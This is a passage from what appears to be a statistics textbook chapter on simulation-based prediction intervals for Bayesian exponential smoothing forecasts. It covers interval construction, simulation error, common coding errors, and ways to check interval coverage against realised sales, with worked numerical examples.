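Suppose the standard normal numbers for weeks 6 and 7 are 0.5 and −1.0. A real program would generate new numbers for each path, but using the same pair here isolates the effect of the parameters. For draw A, the first innovation is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so simulated sales in week 6 are 103.60 + 2.5 = 106.10. The level rises by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to 104.10. The second innovation is −1.0 × 5 = −5, so sales in week 7 are 104.10 − 5 = 99.10.

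For draw B, the first innovation is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so sales in week 6 are 109.04. The level rises by 0.6 × 2 to 108.24, and an innovation of −4 gives sales of 104.24 in week 7.

Using 4,000 draws would give 4,000 such paths. The simulated values for week 6 represent the forecast distribution one week ahead, and those for week 7 represent the distribution two weeks ahead.

### Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals

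The most common interval leaves equal probability above and below it. For a 95 per cent interval from 4,000 simulated values, the limits are roughly the 100th and 3,900th values when sorted from smallest to largest. The chapter *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* uses the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles of 5,000 simulated values to form a 90 per cent interval for a French company's quarterly exports sixteen quarters ahead. Its paths all start from one fitted model, so the result is a plug-in interval, but the quantiles of posterior draws are taken in the same way.

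A highest-density interval contains the most probable values. If the distribution has a single peak, it is also the shortest interval with the stated probability. Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, describe the direct way to compute it, which is to sort the simulated values and choose the shortest window that contains 95 per cent of them. With 4,000 values, there are 201 windows to compare.

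Snyder and colleagues instead deleted the 5 per cent of simulated values furthest from the point forecast and took the smallest and largest remaining values as the limits of the interval.

For a symmetric distribution with one peak, all of these rules give the same limits apart from simulation error. They differ when the distribution is skewed, as it often is for models with percentage errors. For example, if the logarithm of sales some months ahead has a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5 and median sales are 100, mean sales are 113.

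| Rule | 95 per cent interval | Probability below | Probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tails | 38 to 266 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Highest density | 26 to 232 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Deleting the values furthest from the mean | lowest simulated value to 228 | 0% | 5.0% |

A planner who stocks up to the upper limit would run out in 2.5 per cent of cases with the equal-tailed interval but in 4.6 per cent with the highest-density interval. The equal-tailed interval is easier to use for stock decisions because each limit is a fixed quantile of the forecast distribution.

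Highest-density intervals also depend on the scale of measurement. In the example, the highest-density interval for the logarithm of sales converts back to 38 to 266 units, the same as the equal-tailed interval. Equal-tailed limits are the same under any such transformation once converted back to units.

The case for the highest-density interval is strongest when the most likely value lies at a boundary. For a slow-selling product whose demand has an exponential distribution with mean 10, the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.25 to 37 and leaves out the values closest to zero, which are the most likely. The highest-density interval runs from 0 to 30. Liu and colleagues strongly prefer the shortest interval in such cases, and add an artificial data point at the boundary so that the computed interval can reach it.

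The shortest window is also noisier, and it tends to be too short because the search favours windows that are short by chance. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in 20,000 repetitions with 500 draws each, for normal and t distributions. As a remedy, they replace each limit with a weighted average of the simulated values around it, choosing the weights to minimise the expected squared error.

### Simulation error

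The 100th smallest of 4,000 simulated values is only an estimate of the 2.5 per cent quantile. Each independent simulated value has a probability of 0.025 of falling below the true quantile, so the share that does so has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.025 \times 0.975}{4000}} \approx 0.0025,$$

or 0.25 percentage points. The actual probability below the estimated limit will usually be between 2.0 and 3.0 per cent. For the probability between the two limits of a 95 per cent interval, the standard error is 0.34 points.

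Dividing the standard error by the density of the forecast distribution at the quantile gives the error in units of sales. (The variance formula in Vehtari and colleagues should divide by the square of the density, not by the density as printed.) For a normal distribution and 4,000 independent draws, the result is the 0.04 standard deviations mentioned earlier.

Interval limits need more draws than averages do. For a normal distribution, it takes about 7 times as many draws to estimate the 2.5 per cent quantile as precisely as the mean, and about 24 times as many for the 0.5 per cent quantile. *bayesics* (2026), which describes an R package, gives a regression example with 25 observations in which the standard error of the lower limit of a 95 per cent interval was three to four times the simulation error that software reported for the posterior mean. Users who look only at the error for the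 mean will therefore be overconfident about the limits. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) observes that researchers almost always report MCMC quantiles without their simulation error.

When the draws are correlated, the effective sample size takes the place of 4,000. If 4,000 draws are worth only 1,000 independent ones, the standard error of the tail probability doubles to 0.49 points. Vehtari and colleagues provide a procedure that does not require estimating the density:

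1. Mark each simulated value as 1 if it lies below the estimated quantile and 0 otherwise, and compute the effective sample size $S$ of this series of ones and zeros.
2. Find the 5 and 95 per cent points of a beta distribution with parameters $0.025S + 1$ and $0.975S + 1$. For $S$ = 1,000, they are about 1.8 and 3.5 per cent.
3. Read off the simulated values at those positions. Out of 4,000, these are roughly the 73rd and 139th smallest, and they form a 90 per cent error range for the limit.

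Dependence between MCMC draws often affects forecasts less than parameter estimates, because every path has new innovations. Suppose α has a posterior mean of 0.3 and standard deviation of 0.1, σ is 10, and the current level is the same in every draw. Twelve weeks ahead, differences between draws account for only about 1 per cent of the variance of the zero-one indicators used to estimate a tail probability. Even if ten MCMC draws give only as much information as one independent draw, the standard error of the estimated probability rises by only about 5 per cent. In a trend model with a long horizon, the draws differ much more, so their dependence matters more.

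Simulating several paths for each draw reduces the error. In the same example, ten paths per draw lower the standard error from 0.25 to about 0.08 points. The extra paths add almost no computing time for a model that takes Stan a minute to fit, since each path requires only a few additions and multiplications.

### Averaging the exact distributions

For models with additive states and normal errors, the forecaster can leave out the random innovations altogether. Given draw $i$, the observation $h$ periods ahead has a normal distribution with mean $\ell_n^{(i)}$ and variance $\sigma_i^2[1+(h-1)\alpha_i^2]$. Averaging the cumulative distribution functions over all $M$ draws gives

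$$F(x) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\ell_n^{(i)}}{\sigma_i\sqrt{1+(h-1)\alpha_i^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The lower limit is the $x$ at which $F(x)$ = 0.025. Because $F$ always increases with $x$, a computer can find it by repeatedly halving a range that contains it.

If the posterior consisted only of draws A and B with equal weight, the equation for week 6 would be

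$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-103.60}{5}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-107.04}{4}\right)=0.025.$$

At $x$ = 95.3, the first term is 0.024 and the second is 0.001, which sum to 0.025, so the lower limit is 95.3. The upper limit, found in the same way, is 114.3. Draw A alone has limits of 93.8 and 113.4, and draw B has 99.2 and 114.9. Averaging these limits gives 96.5 and 114.1, an interval that is too narrow because nearly all the probability in the lower tail comes from draw A.

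Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, called this the mixture-of-parameters method and compared it with methods that use simulated future values. They generated dependent, MCMC-like draws for which they knew the true forecast distribution, a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. They measured error as the squared difference between the estimated and true cumulative distribution functions, integrated over all outcomes. Averaging the exact distributions from 150 draws gave a lower median error than smoothing a histogram of 20,000 simulated values. Fitting a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values left some error however many draws they used, because the true distribution was not normal.

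Krüger and colleagues also forecast US GDP growth over 74 quarters with 16 chains, and again the scores of the mixture-of-parameters method varied least from chain to chain. In the twelve-week example above, averaging exact distributions reduces the standard error of the tail probability about ninefold. Achieving the same reduction without this averaging would take about 80 times as many draws. The gain is smaller when the draws differ more in their current level or trend.

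The method needs a formula for the forecast distribution under each draw. Models with multiplicative seasonality or t-distributed errors have no such formula beyond the first period, so Krüger and colleagues recommend using the simulated values themselves. A compromise is to simulate each path up to the period before the target, then average the exact one-step distributions for the target period. This removes only the randomness of the final innovation, so it helps most at short horizons.

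### Totals over several periods

Summing the values along each stored path and taking quantiles of the totals gives the interval for a total over several weeks. In the hand example, the two-week totals are 106.10 + 99.10 = 205.20 for draw A and 109.04 + 104.24 = 213.28 for draw B.

The simulated values in each path must stay together, because shuffling them separately for each week removes the correlation between weeks. For example, shuffling could combine week 6 of draw A with week 7 of draw B. The totals would then be 210.34 and 208.14, which differ by 2.2 units instead of 8.1.

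The interval for a total cannot be calculated from the weekly interval limits alone. With α = 0.3 and known parameters, the total over twelve weeks has a standard deviation of 9.9σ. Treating the weeks as independent gives 4.2σ, so the interval is less than half as wide as it should be. Adding up the weekly lower limits and the weekly upper limits separately corresponds to a standard deviation of 14.6σ and makes the interval 48 per cent too wide. Sample paths, unlike quantiles, can be aggregated over time, as *working with forecast sample paths* on Tim Radtke's site notes.

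OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* shows the method on monthly Australian gas production. It simulates 10,000 six-month paths from a fitted model and adds up each one. Every path uses the same parameter estimates, so a Bayesian version would differ only in taking a new posterior draw for each path. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* extends the method to deliveries that arrive irregularly. The simulation first draws a random delivery time for each path, for instance from a Poisson distribution, and then adds up sales over that many periods.

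Paths are also useful for estimating quantities other than totals. The share of paths in which cumulative sales exceed the stock before the next delivery estimates the probability of running out, and the highest weekly values, one from each path, give a distribution for sales in the busiest week.

### Common errors

If a program stores each draw's forecast mean instead of a simulated observation, the quantiles reflect only uncertainty about the mean, and the resulting interval is usually far too narrow for future observations. Users can also make this mistake when reading a chart. Orbit, for instance, can plot intervals for the trend and the seasonal component next to the prediction interval, but only the prediction interval applies to future observations.

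A program that averages the posterior draws and then simulates from the averaged parameters produces a plug-in forecast, no matter how many paths it simulates. Draws A and B average to α = 0.4, a starting level of 100.5 and σ = 4.5. Running these values through the data gives a current level of 105.9 and a week 6 interval from 97.1 to 114.7, compared with 95.3 to 114.3 from the mixture. Orbit offers this averaging as an option in its MCMC estimation but uses all the draws by default.

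A program can combine parameters from different draws if it summarises each parameter separately and then samples from the summaries, or if it sorts the columns of the table independently. This loses the posterior correlations and may make the interval too wide or too narrow. If draws A and B exchanged their values of σ, the average noise variance twelve weeks ahead would rise from 58 to 74. For a straight-line trend estimated from 20 observations, errors in the current level and the growth rate tend to have the same sign, so pairing the two at random reduces the variance due to parameter uncertainty twelve weeks ahead from 0.75σ² to 0.40σ².

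Each simulated innovation has to change the level, trend and season, as a real one would. In the NumPyro Holt-Winters program, written for version 0.9.2, the states stop changing after the last observation and the noise has the same size at every horizon, so the interval widens only through parameter uncertainty. If the true model has α = 0.3 and no trend, and the parameters are known, a 95 per cent interval with states frozen this way would contain sales twelve weeks ahead only 84 per cent of the time. With a trend and β = 0.05, the figure is 61 per cent.

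Running more chains does not fix this. The program has to generate each simulated value before it updates the states, use that value where it now uses the observation, and advance the trend one period at a time. In the observed period, the generated value equals the data, so the fit stays the same.

Smyl and colleagues keep the last set of seasonal factors fixed during simulation, because these factors are meant to adapt to new data and the forecast period has none. This argument is reasonable for the point forecast, since future innovations average zero, but it does not hold for the spread, because the model implies that the seasonal pattern will keep changing unpredictably. The same argument would also justify freezing the level, which their simulation does update.

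Their model is multiplicative, but the formula for additive seasonality without a trend gives an idea of how much freezing the seasonal values narrows the intervals. Freezing them removes the term σ²γk(2α + γ) from the forecast variance, where $k$ is the number of complete seasonal cycles before the target period. The first year is unaffected because $k$ is 0. For quarterly data sixteen quarters ahead, $k$ is 3, and the interval is 4 per cent too narrow with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, but 15 per cent too narrow with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.3.

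To check that the simulation updates the level and stores simulated observations, the forecaster can run it with every posterior draw set to the same values, for example α = 0.3 and σ = 10. Twelve weeks ahead, the standard deviation of 4,000 simulated values should be about 14.1, give or take 0.2. A result near 10 means that the level is frozen, and a result of zero means that the program has stored expected values. To check that each draw's parameters are paired with the right level, the forecaster can run the recursion for a few rows of the original table and compare the resulting levels with those that the sampler stored.

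## How coverage is checked against realised data

Even when the sampler has converged and the simulated paths are correct, 95 per cent intervals can contain only 80 per cent of later sales, so the forecaster has to compare the intervals with the outcomes. The meaning of the resulting percentage depends on which intervals and outcomes are included.

### What a coverage figure describes

At a single forecast origin, a prediction interval is a pair of fixed numbers, and its coverage is the probability that the future observation will fall between them. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* calls this the conditional coverage probability. In the constant-level example, four weeks of sales gave an interval from 89.8 to 114.7. If the true level is 100 and the true σ is 4, next week's sales will fall inside it with probability 99.5 per cent. If σ is 8, the probability is 87 per cent. Nobody can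 measure this probability on real data, because each origin has only one outcome, which either falls inside the interval or doesn't.

Unconditional coverage is the average of the conditional coverage over all the data sets that the process could have produced. It is a property of the method, and the 95 per cent of the t interval is an unconditional coverage. A simulation can estimate unconditional coverage directly by generating thousands of series from the same parameters.

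With real data, a forecaster can calculate the hit rate over many forecast origins of one series or over many series. The rate over many origins measures coverage for that series, for example that the intervals covered a product's sales 93 per cent of the time over the past five years. It is a guide to next year only if the product keeps behaving in the same way. The rate over many series measures the method's coverage across a population, such as a retailer's whole range, but a manager can learn little from it about any one product. Average coverage is 95 per cent, for example, if coverage is 99 per cent for half the products and 91 per cent for the other half.

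### The rolling-origin test

Suppose a forecaster has 120 months of data and wants to test intervals up to twelve months ahead.

1. Fit the model to the first 60 months only, so that month 60 is the forecast origin.
2. Simulate paths from the posterior draws and form an interval for each horizon from 1 to 12.
3. For each horizon, record whether the value that later occurred lies inside, above or below the interval.
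4. Move the origin to month 61, refit the model with the extra observation, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. When the data run out, compute the hit rate separately for each horizon.

Growing the sample from 60 to 119 months gives 60 forecasts one month ahead and 49 forecasts twelve months ahead. The hit rate therefore mixes the coverage of short and long samples. To measure coverage at 60 months alone, a forecaster can drop the oldest month each time a new one is added.

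Every decision based on the data has to use only observations up to the forecast origin. This includes choosing between models with and without a trend, setting the scale of the priors and removing outliers. If the forecaster tunes a prior on all 120 months, the prior contains information about the test period, and the hit rate will probably be too high.

In-sample residuals cannot show whether prediction intervals will cover new data at the stated rate. According to Zaborowski and colleagues, Makridakis and Winkler stressed in 1989 that out-of-sample forecast errors matter more for forecasting than in-sample residuals. Because σ is estimated from the in-sample residuals, roughly 95 per cent of them lie within 1.96 estimated standard deviations of zero if they look normal, even when the model is badly overfitted.

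Refitting with MCMC is slow. Smyl and colleagues reported 50 seconds per series for Stan on yearly data. At that speed, refitting at 49 origins for each of 1,000 products would take four weeks on one processor core. The Gibbs sampler would need about two days. A faster test refits only every sixth month and, in between, runs the recursion through the new observations with the draws from the last refit. This is a fair test if the forecaster works the same way in practice.

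### The sampling error of a hit rate

If $n$ forecasts are independent and each interval has coverage $p$, the number of hits has a binomial distribution, and the hit rate has standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 95 per cent intervals and 100 forecasts, the standard error of the hit rate is 2.2 percentage points. If the forecaster counts 90 hits, the hit rate is 2.3 standard errors too low. Correct intervals would produce 90 or fewer hits with a probability of 2.8 per cent, so this result is weak evidence of undercoverage. Testing 36 products in this way would produce one such result by chance, on average. The test also misses many faulty intervals. If the true coverage is 90 per cent, the probability of 90 or fewer hits is only 55 per cent.

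Detecting a small shortfall takes far more data. In the constant-level case with 50 observations, the plug-in interval covers 93.9 per cent of outcomes, 1.1 points below the nominal 95. That shortfall equals two standard errors only after about 1,600 independent forecasts, or thirty years of weekly data. Showing that one method covers more than another on the same outcomes takes fewer forecasts. If the Bayesian interval always contains the plug-in interval, only outcomes inside the Bayesian interval but outside the plug-in interval contribute to the difference in coverage, and a difference of 1.1 points equals two standard errors after about 360 forecasts.

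### Overlapping forecasts and related series

The binomial formula assumes independent hits. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) notes that this holds for correct one-step-ahead forecasts, but hits at horizon $h$ can be dependent up to $h-1$ periods apart. Twelve-week forecasts made one week apart share eleven of their twelve innovations, so one large shock can cause several misses in a row.

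In simple smoothing with α = 0.3 and known parameters, the errors of two successive twelve-week forecasts have a correlation of 0.60, and their hits have a correlation of about 0.21. Together, the correlations at all eleven lags almost triple the variance of the hit rate. With 100 weekly origins, the standard error is then 3.7 percentage points instead of 2.2, so the 100 forecasts estimate coverage about as precisely as 34 independent ones would. A count of 90 hits is only 1.3 standard errors below the expected 95, which is weak evidence that coverage is below 95%.

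Related series cause a bigger problem. If a shop forecasts 1,000 products for the same week, a public holiday or a heatwave can push many of them out of their intervals at once. If the errors of any two products have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between their hits is about 0.05. The standard error of the hit rate across all products is then 4.9 points, compared with 0.7 if they were independent. The thousand products give about as much information as twenty independent forecasts, and adding another thousand would barely reduce the standard error. Testing at 20 widely spaced origins would reduce it to about 1.1 points. The forecaster can also estimate the standard error without a formula, by computing the hit rate at each origin and measuring how much these rates vary.

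### Tails, horizons and volatile periods

A 95 per cent interval can have the right total coverage even if its misses are split unevenly between the two sides. If 5 per cent of outcomes miss the interval and all of them lie above it, a planner who stocks up to the upper limit runs out twice as often as expected. The forecaster should therefore compare the share of misses on each side with 2.5 per cent. This check is weak with 100 forecasts, because only about five misses are expected, and even when both tails are correct, five misses all fall on the same side with probability 1/16.

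Pooling horizons can hide errors in the same way. Coverage of 98 per cent one month ahead and 92 per cent twelve months ahead averages 95 per cent. As the variance calculations for α and the trend showed, errors in a plug-in interval often grow with the horizon, so coverage at long horizons matters most. In electricity markets, *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) tests the intervals separately for each hour of the day.

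Coverage errors from changing volatility can also cancel out in the average. Suppose the innovations have a standard deviation of 2 in calm weeks and 6 in volatile weeks, with half the year spent in each. An interval that always extends 9.9 units either side of the forecast covers practically all calm weeks and 90 per cent of volatile ones, so its average coverage is 95 per cent. Yet it is far too wide in calm weeks and too narrow in volatile weeks, when the manager needs it most. An exponential smoothing model with a constant σ tends to produce this pattern.

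Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most studies assumed a constant error variance even when it clearly was not constant, and tested only the average coverage. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, set out the hypotheses that Christoffersen proposed to test instead:

- Unconditional coverage: the probability of a miss equals the stated rate, here 5 per cent.
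- Independence: past misses carry no information about future ones, so misses do not cluster.
- Conditional coverage: both conditions hold, so that the probability of a miss is 5 per cent whatever the earlier hits and misses were.

Christoffersen's tests are likelihood ratio tests, which compare how probable the observed sequence is with and without the hypothesis. For unconditional coverage with $x$ misses in $n$ forecasts, the statistic is

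$$2\Big[(n-x)\log\frac{1-x/n}{0.95} + x\log\frac{x/n}{0.05}\Big].$$

A likelihood-ratio test can check whether 95 per cent prediction intervals miss the realised value 5 per cent of the time. With 10 misses in 100 forecasts, the test statistic is 4.1. This is just above 3.84, the 5 per cent critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test rejects correct coverage at that level.

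The independence test allows the miss rate to depend on whether the previous forecast was a hit or a miss. Suppose 100 weekly forecasts have misses in weeks 20, 21, 22, 60 and 61. Average coverage is exactly the nominal 95 per cent, but the misses are clustered. Of the 94 hits that have a following week, 2 are followed by a miss, compared with 3 of the 5 misses. The sequence is much more probable with miss rates of 2 per cent after a hit and 60 per cent after a miss than with a single rate of 5 per cent. The test statistic is 13.5, well above the critical value of 3.84. To test conditional coverage, the forecaster adds this statistic to the one for average coverage and compares the sum with 5.99.

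The independence test checks only for dependence between consecutive periods. A monthly forecast that misses every December would pass it, because each miss follows eleven hits. Dumitrescu and colleagues mention a 2002 variant by Clements and Taylor, a logistic regression that can detect such periodic patterns. Their own method splits the sequence into blocks of, say, 25 forecasts and tests whether the number of misses per block follows a binomial distribution. This can detect dependence between misses several periods apart.

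All these tests assume one-step forecasts. At a horizon of twelve weeks, even correct intervals produce clustered misses, so a forecaster should apply the tests only to every twelfth forecast. That leaves 8 or 9 forecasts out of 100, too few for a useful test of a 95 per cent interval, so long-horizon coverage is very hard to verify in a single series.

### The probability integral transform

Correct coverage at 95 per cent does not show whether the 50 or 80 per cent interval from the same forecast distribution also has correct coverage. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, recalls that testing a whole distribution first seemed hopeless because it implies infinitely many intervals. The solution was the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast distribution gave to values below the one that occurred. With posterior predictive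 simulations, the PIT is the share of simulated values below actual sales.

The table uses the first shop again, with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 100, and gives the PIT for normal forecasts with two values of σ.

| Week | Forecast | Sales | PIT, σ = 4 | PIT, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 0.84 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 102 | 98 | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 100 | 106 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 103 | 101 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

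An observation lies inside the central 95 per cent interval when its probability integral transform is between 0.025 and 0.975. All four observations lie inside the interval when σ = 4, but only the week 4 observation does when σ = 2.

If the forecast distributions are correct, the one-step PIT values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram of a few hundred values shows how the forecasts go wrong. Values piled up at both ends mean the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. If most values are high, the forecasts tend to be too low.

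A forecast can have an even histogram without being useful. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. The probabilities match the frequencies but do not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

### Scores that combine width and misses

A forecaster can reach 95 per cent coverage by issuing an extremely wide interval nineteen times out of twenty and an extremely narrow one the twentieth time. Choosing the shortest interval among those with correct coverage addresses this problem, but Askanazi and colleagues point out that the rule cannot rank two intervals that both fall short of the required coverage. They also warn against scoring intervals by width minus a fixed multiple of coverage, because an interval of almost no length can then get the best score.

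The interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972, avoids this by making the penalty grow with the size of the miss. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss with probability $a$, and an outcome $y$, the score is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{a}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{a}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a 95 per cent interval, $2/a$ is 40, so each unit by which sales miss the interval costs as much as 40 units of width.

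If sales are 104, an interval from 96 to 108 scores 12 and one from 90 to 114 scores 24, so the narrow interval is better. If sales are 111, the narrow interval misses by 3 and scores 12 + 40 × 3 = 132, while the wide one still scores 24. Which interval is better on average depends on how often sales fall outside the narrow one. The table uses normally distributed sales with mean 102 and standard deviation 4, and adds the correct interval for that distribution.

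| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 to 108 | 86.6% | 12.0 | 9.4 | 21.4 |
| 94.2 to 109.8 | 95.0% | 15.7 | 3.0 | 18.7 |
| 90 to 114 | 99.7% | 24.0 | 0.1 | 24.1 |

The correct interval has the lowest average score. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the score every week and subtracts 40 in each week when sales exceed the new limit. This lowers the average score only if sales exceed the new limit in more than one week in 40, so the best upper limit is the 97.5 per cent quantile. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in.

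The interval score therefore assumes equal tails. In the earlier example with skewed sales, the highest-density interval has a worse expected interval score than the equal-tailed one (about 315 against 296), although it is shorter. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that there may be no satisfactory way to compare intervals when the forecasters' quantiles are unknown, and they recommend comparing whole distributions instead. Anyone running a comparison should at least tell the forecasters beforehand which quantiles to report.

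A product that sells 10,000 units a week has larger scores than one that sells 10. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS) removes the units by dividing the average score over $H$ horizons by the average change from one season to the next in the data used for fitting:

$$\mathrm{MSIS} = \frac{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H} S_{n+h}}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of periods in a year, or 1 for data without a season. For weekly sales of 102, 98, 105, 110 and 107 with $m = 1$, the average absolute change is 4.75, so an average interval score of 19 gives an MSIS of 4.0. If the series hardly moved before the forecast origin, the denominator is close to zero, and one such product can dominate the average MSIS across a large product range.

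The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast distribution $F$. Gneiting gives it in two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx = \mathrm{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. The second form is convenient for simulated values. Suppose a forecast consists of four equally likely values, 96, 100, 104 and 110, and actual sales are 105. The average distance from the outcome is 5. The average distance between two values drawn from the forecast is 5.75, and subtracting half of it gives a CRPS of 2.1. For a point forecast the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so the score is in units of sales and can compare point forecasts with distributions.

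The CRPS is not very sensitive to the tails. If the true distribution is normal and a forecaster uses a standard deviation that is 15 per cent too small, the 95 per cent interval covers only 90.4 per cent of outcomes. The expected interval score is 5 per cent worse than for the correct forecast, but the expected CRPS is only 0.6 per cent worse. Two methods with nearly the same CRPS can therefore differ considerably in how often a planner runs out of stock. But interval scores at high coverage levels depend on a few misses, so they are noisy in short tests.

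### Checks on simulated data

When a rolling-origin test finds poor coverage, the fault may lie in the model, the sampler or the simulation code. Simulation-based calibration isolates the last two. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a procedure that works as follows for simple exponential smoothing:

1. Draw α, $\ell_0$ and σ from their prior distributions.
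2. Simulate a series from the model with these values.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated series and keep, say, 99 roughly independent posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws of α lie below the value from step 1.
5. Repeat this several hundred times, and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the prior, the model code and the sampler are consistent, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. A single run shows little, because the true value falls outside a correct program's 95 per cent credible interval one time in twenty, and almost never falls outside the interval of a program whose posterior is far too wide.

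The count works like a PIT for the parameter, and its histogram has the same shapes. For example, a sampler that omits the factor α(1−α) from the change of scale produces draws of α that are too small, which makes high counts too common. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 repetitions per histogram bar, or 400 fits for 20 bars. At the average fitting times for yearly series, 400 fits take under six hours with Stan and about 25 minutes with the Gibbs sampler. The procedure requires a prior that can be sampled from, which rules out the 1/σ² prior.

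To test the forecasting code as well, the forecaster can simulate twelve extra periods, hide them from the sampler, and count the simulated forecasts below each hidden value. A program that freezes the level after the last observation would pass the test for α but produce too many very low and very high counts at long horizons.

Simulation-based calibration checking can miss a faulty program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior, because the counts for every parameter and for hidden future values are still evenly spread. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. They recommend also comparing the likelihood of the simulated series at the true values with its likelihood at the posterior draws, which reveals the fault.

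A sampler may also work for most series that the prior can generate but fail for the one at hand. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) test for this by taking posterior draws for the real data, simulating further data from each draw, refitting the model to the real and simulated data together, and comparing the original draw with the new posterior. In one example with 50 groups of five observations, their version found a problem that the usual version, which draws from the prior, missed even after many repetitions. The test would suit a series like the Castellón hotel data, where α is close to zero and β* is poorly determined.

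All these checks use data simulated from the forecaster's own model, so they cannot show whether the model suits real sales. But simulation is the only way to check an interval for a quantity nobody observes, such as the current level. Tam (2026), in *Bayesian Seasonal Adjustment for Survey Time Series*, used 500 simulated data sets to measure the coverage of intervals for an underlying employment trend.

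A posterior predictive check uses the real series but no later data. The forecaster simulates complete artificial series from the posterior draws and compares a feature, such as the largest weekly jump, with its value in the real series. If the real jump is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the assumption of normal errors is probably wrong. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a failed check may mean either inaccurate inference or a model that cannot generate the data, and that passing alone does not validate a model.

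Posterior predictive checks can be easy to pass because, as Säilynoja and colleagues note, they use the data twice. The posterior for σ comes from the same series that the simulated series have to resemble, so a constant-level model will nearly always reproduce the data's standard deviation, even when the real level drifts. A check on the correlation between successive weeks would expose the drift. The model has no such advantage in the rolling-origin test, because the later observations were not used in the fit.

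### Does a Bayesian probability have to match a frequency?

A Bayesian may object to coverage tests altogether. If a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, a 95 per cent interval does not imply that 95 per cent of such intervals will contain the realised value. The guarantee of correct coverage on average over the prior applies only if one accepts the prior and the model.

Dawid considered forecasters who learn each outcome before issuing the next forecast. He assumed only that they are coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability. He proved that such forecasters must assign probability one to their forecasts matching the observed frequencies in the long run. The result also applies to a sequence of credible intervals, and to any subset of days if each day is selected before its outcome is known, such as all days after a miss.

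Dawid considered this result destructive for the theory of coherence. Suppose 80 of the last 100 temperatures were above the forecaster's median. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, these were independent events with probability one half, so the chance of 80 or more is below one in a billion. Yet a coherent forecaster cannot conclude that the forecasts are badly calibrated, because the forecaster has already taken all past outcomes into account in the forecast for tomorrow. Adjusting the forecasts afterwards to match the observed frequencies would be incoherent.

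Kadane replied in the same journal issue that coherence is a mild requirement of internal consistency, and that a person can be coherent and hopelessly wrong about the weather. He added that no finite run of outcomes determines a long-run limit, and asked what evidence should then persuade a forecaster of miscalibration. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that forecasters who don't know past outcomes expect to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead fall between knowing all past outcomes and knowing none, because each outcome becomes known only after eleven more forecasts have been made. Taking every twelfth forecast restores the condition of Dawid's theorem.

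Dawid had wondered whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. For any prior, one can describe a world in which it is miscalibrated, where it rains with probability 80 per cent whenever the forecast is 30 per cent, with a similar mismatch for every other forecast. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects the long-run criterion as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and proposes a definition under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. That definition does not help a manager who wants to know how often the stock will run out.

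The objection is weak when applied to exponential smoothing software. Dawid himself saw no difficulty when the forecasts come from a constructed statistical system, because its users adopt it tentatively and replace it when it conflicts with reality. A program that uses flat priors to forecast thousands of products does not represent anyone's personal beliefs. Hamaguchi and colleagues make a similar point about meta-analysis, where most analysts choose uninformative priors and then use the intervals as if they were frequentist.

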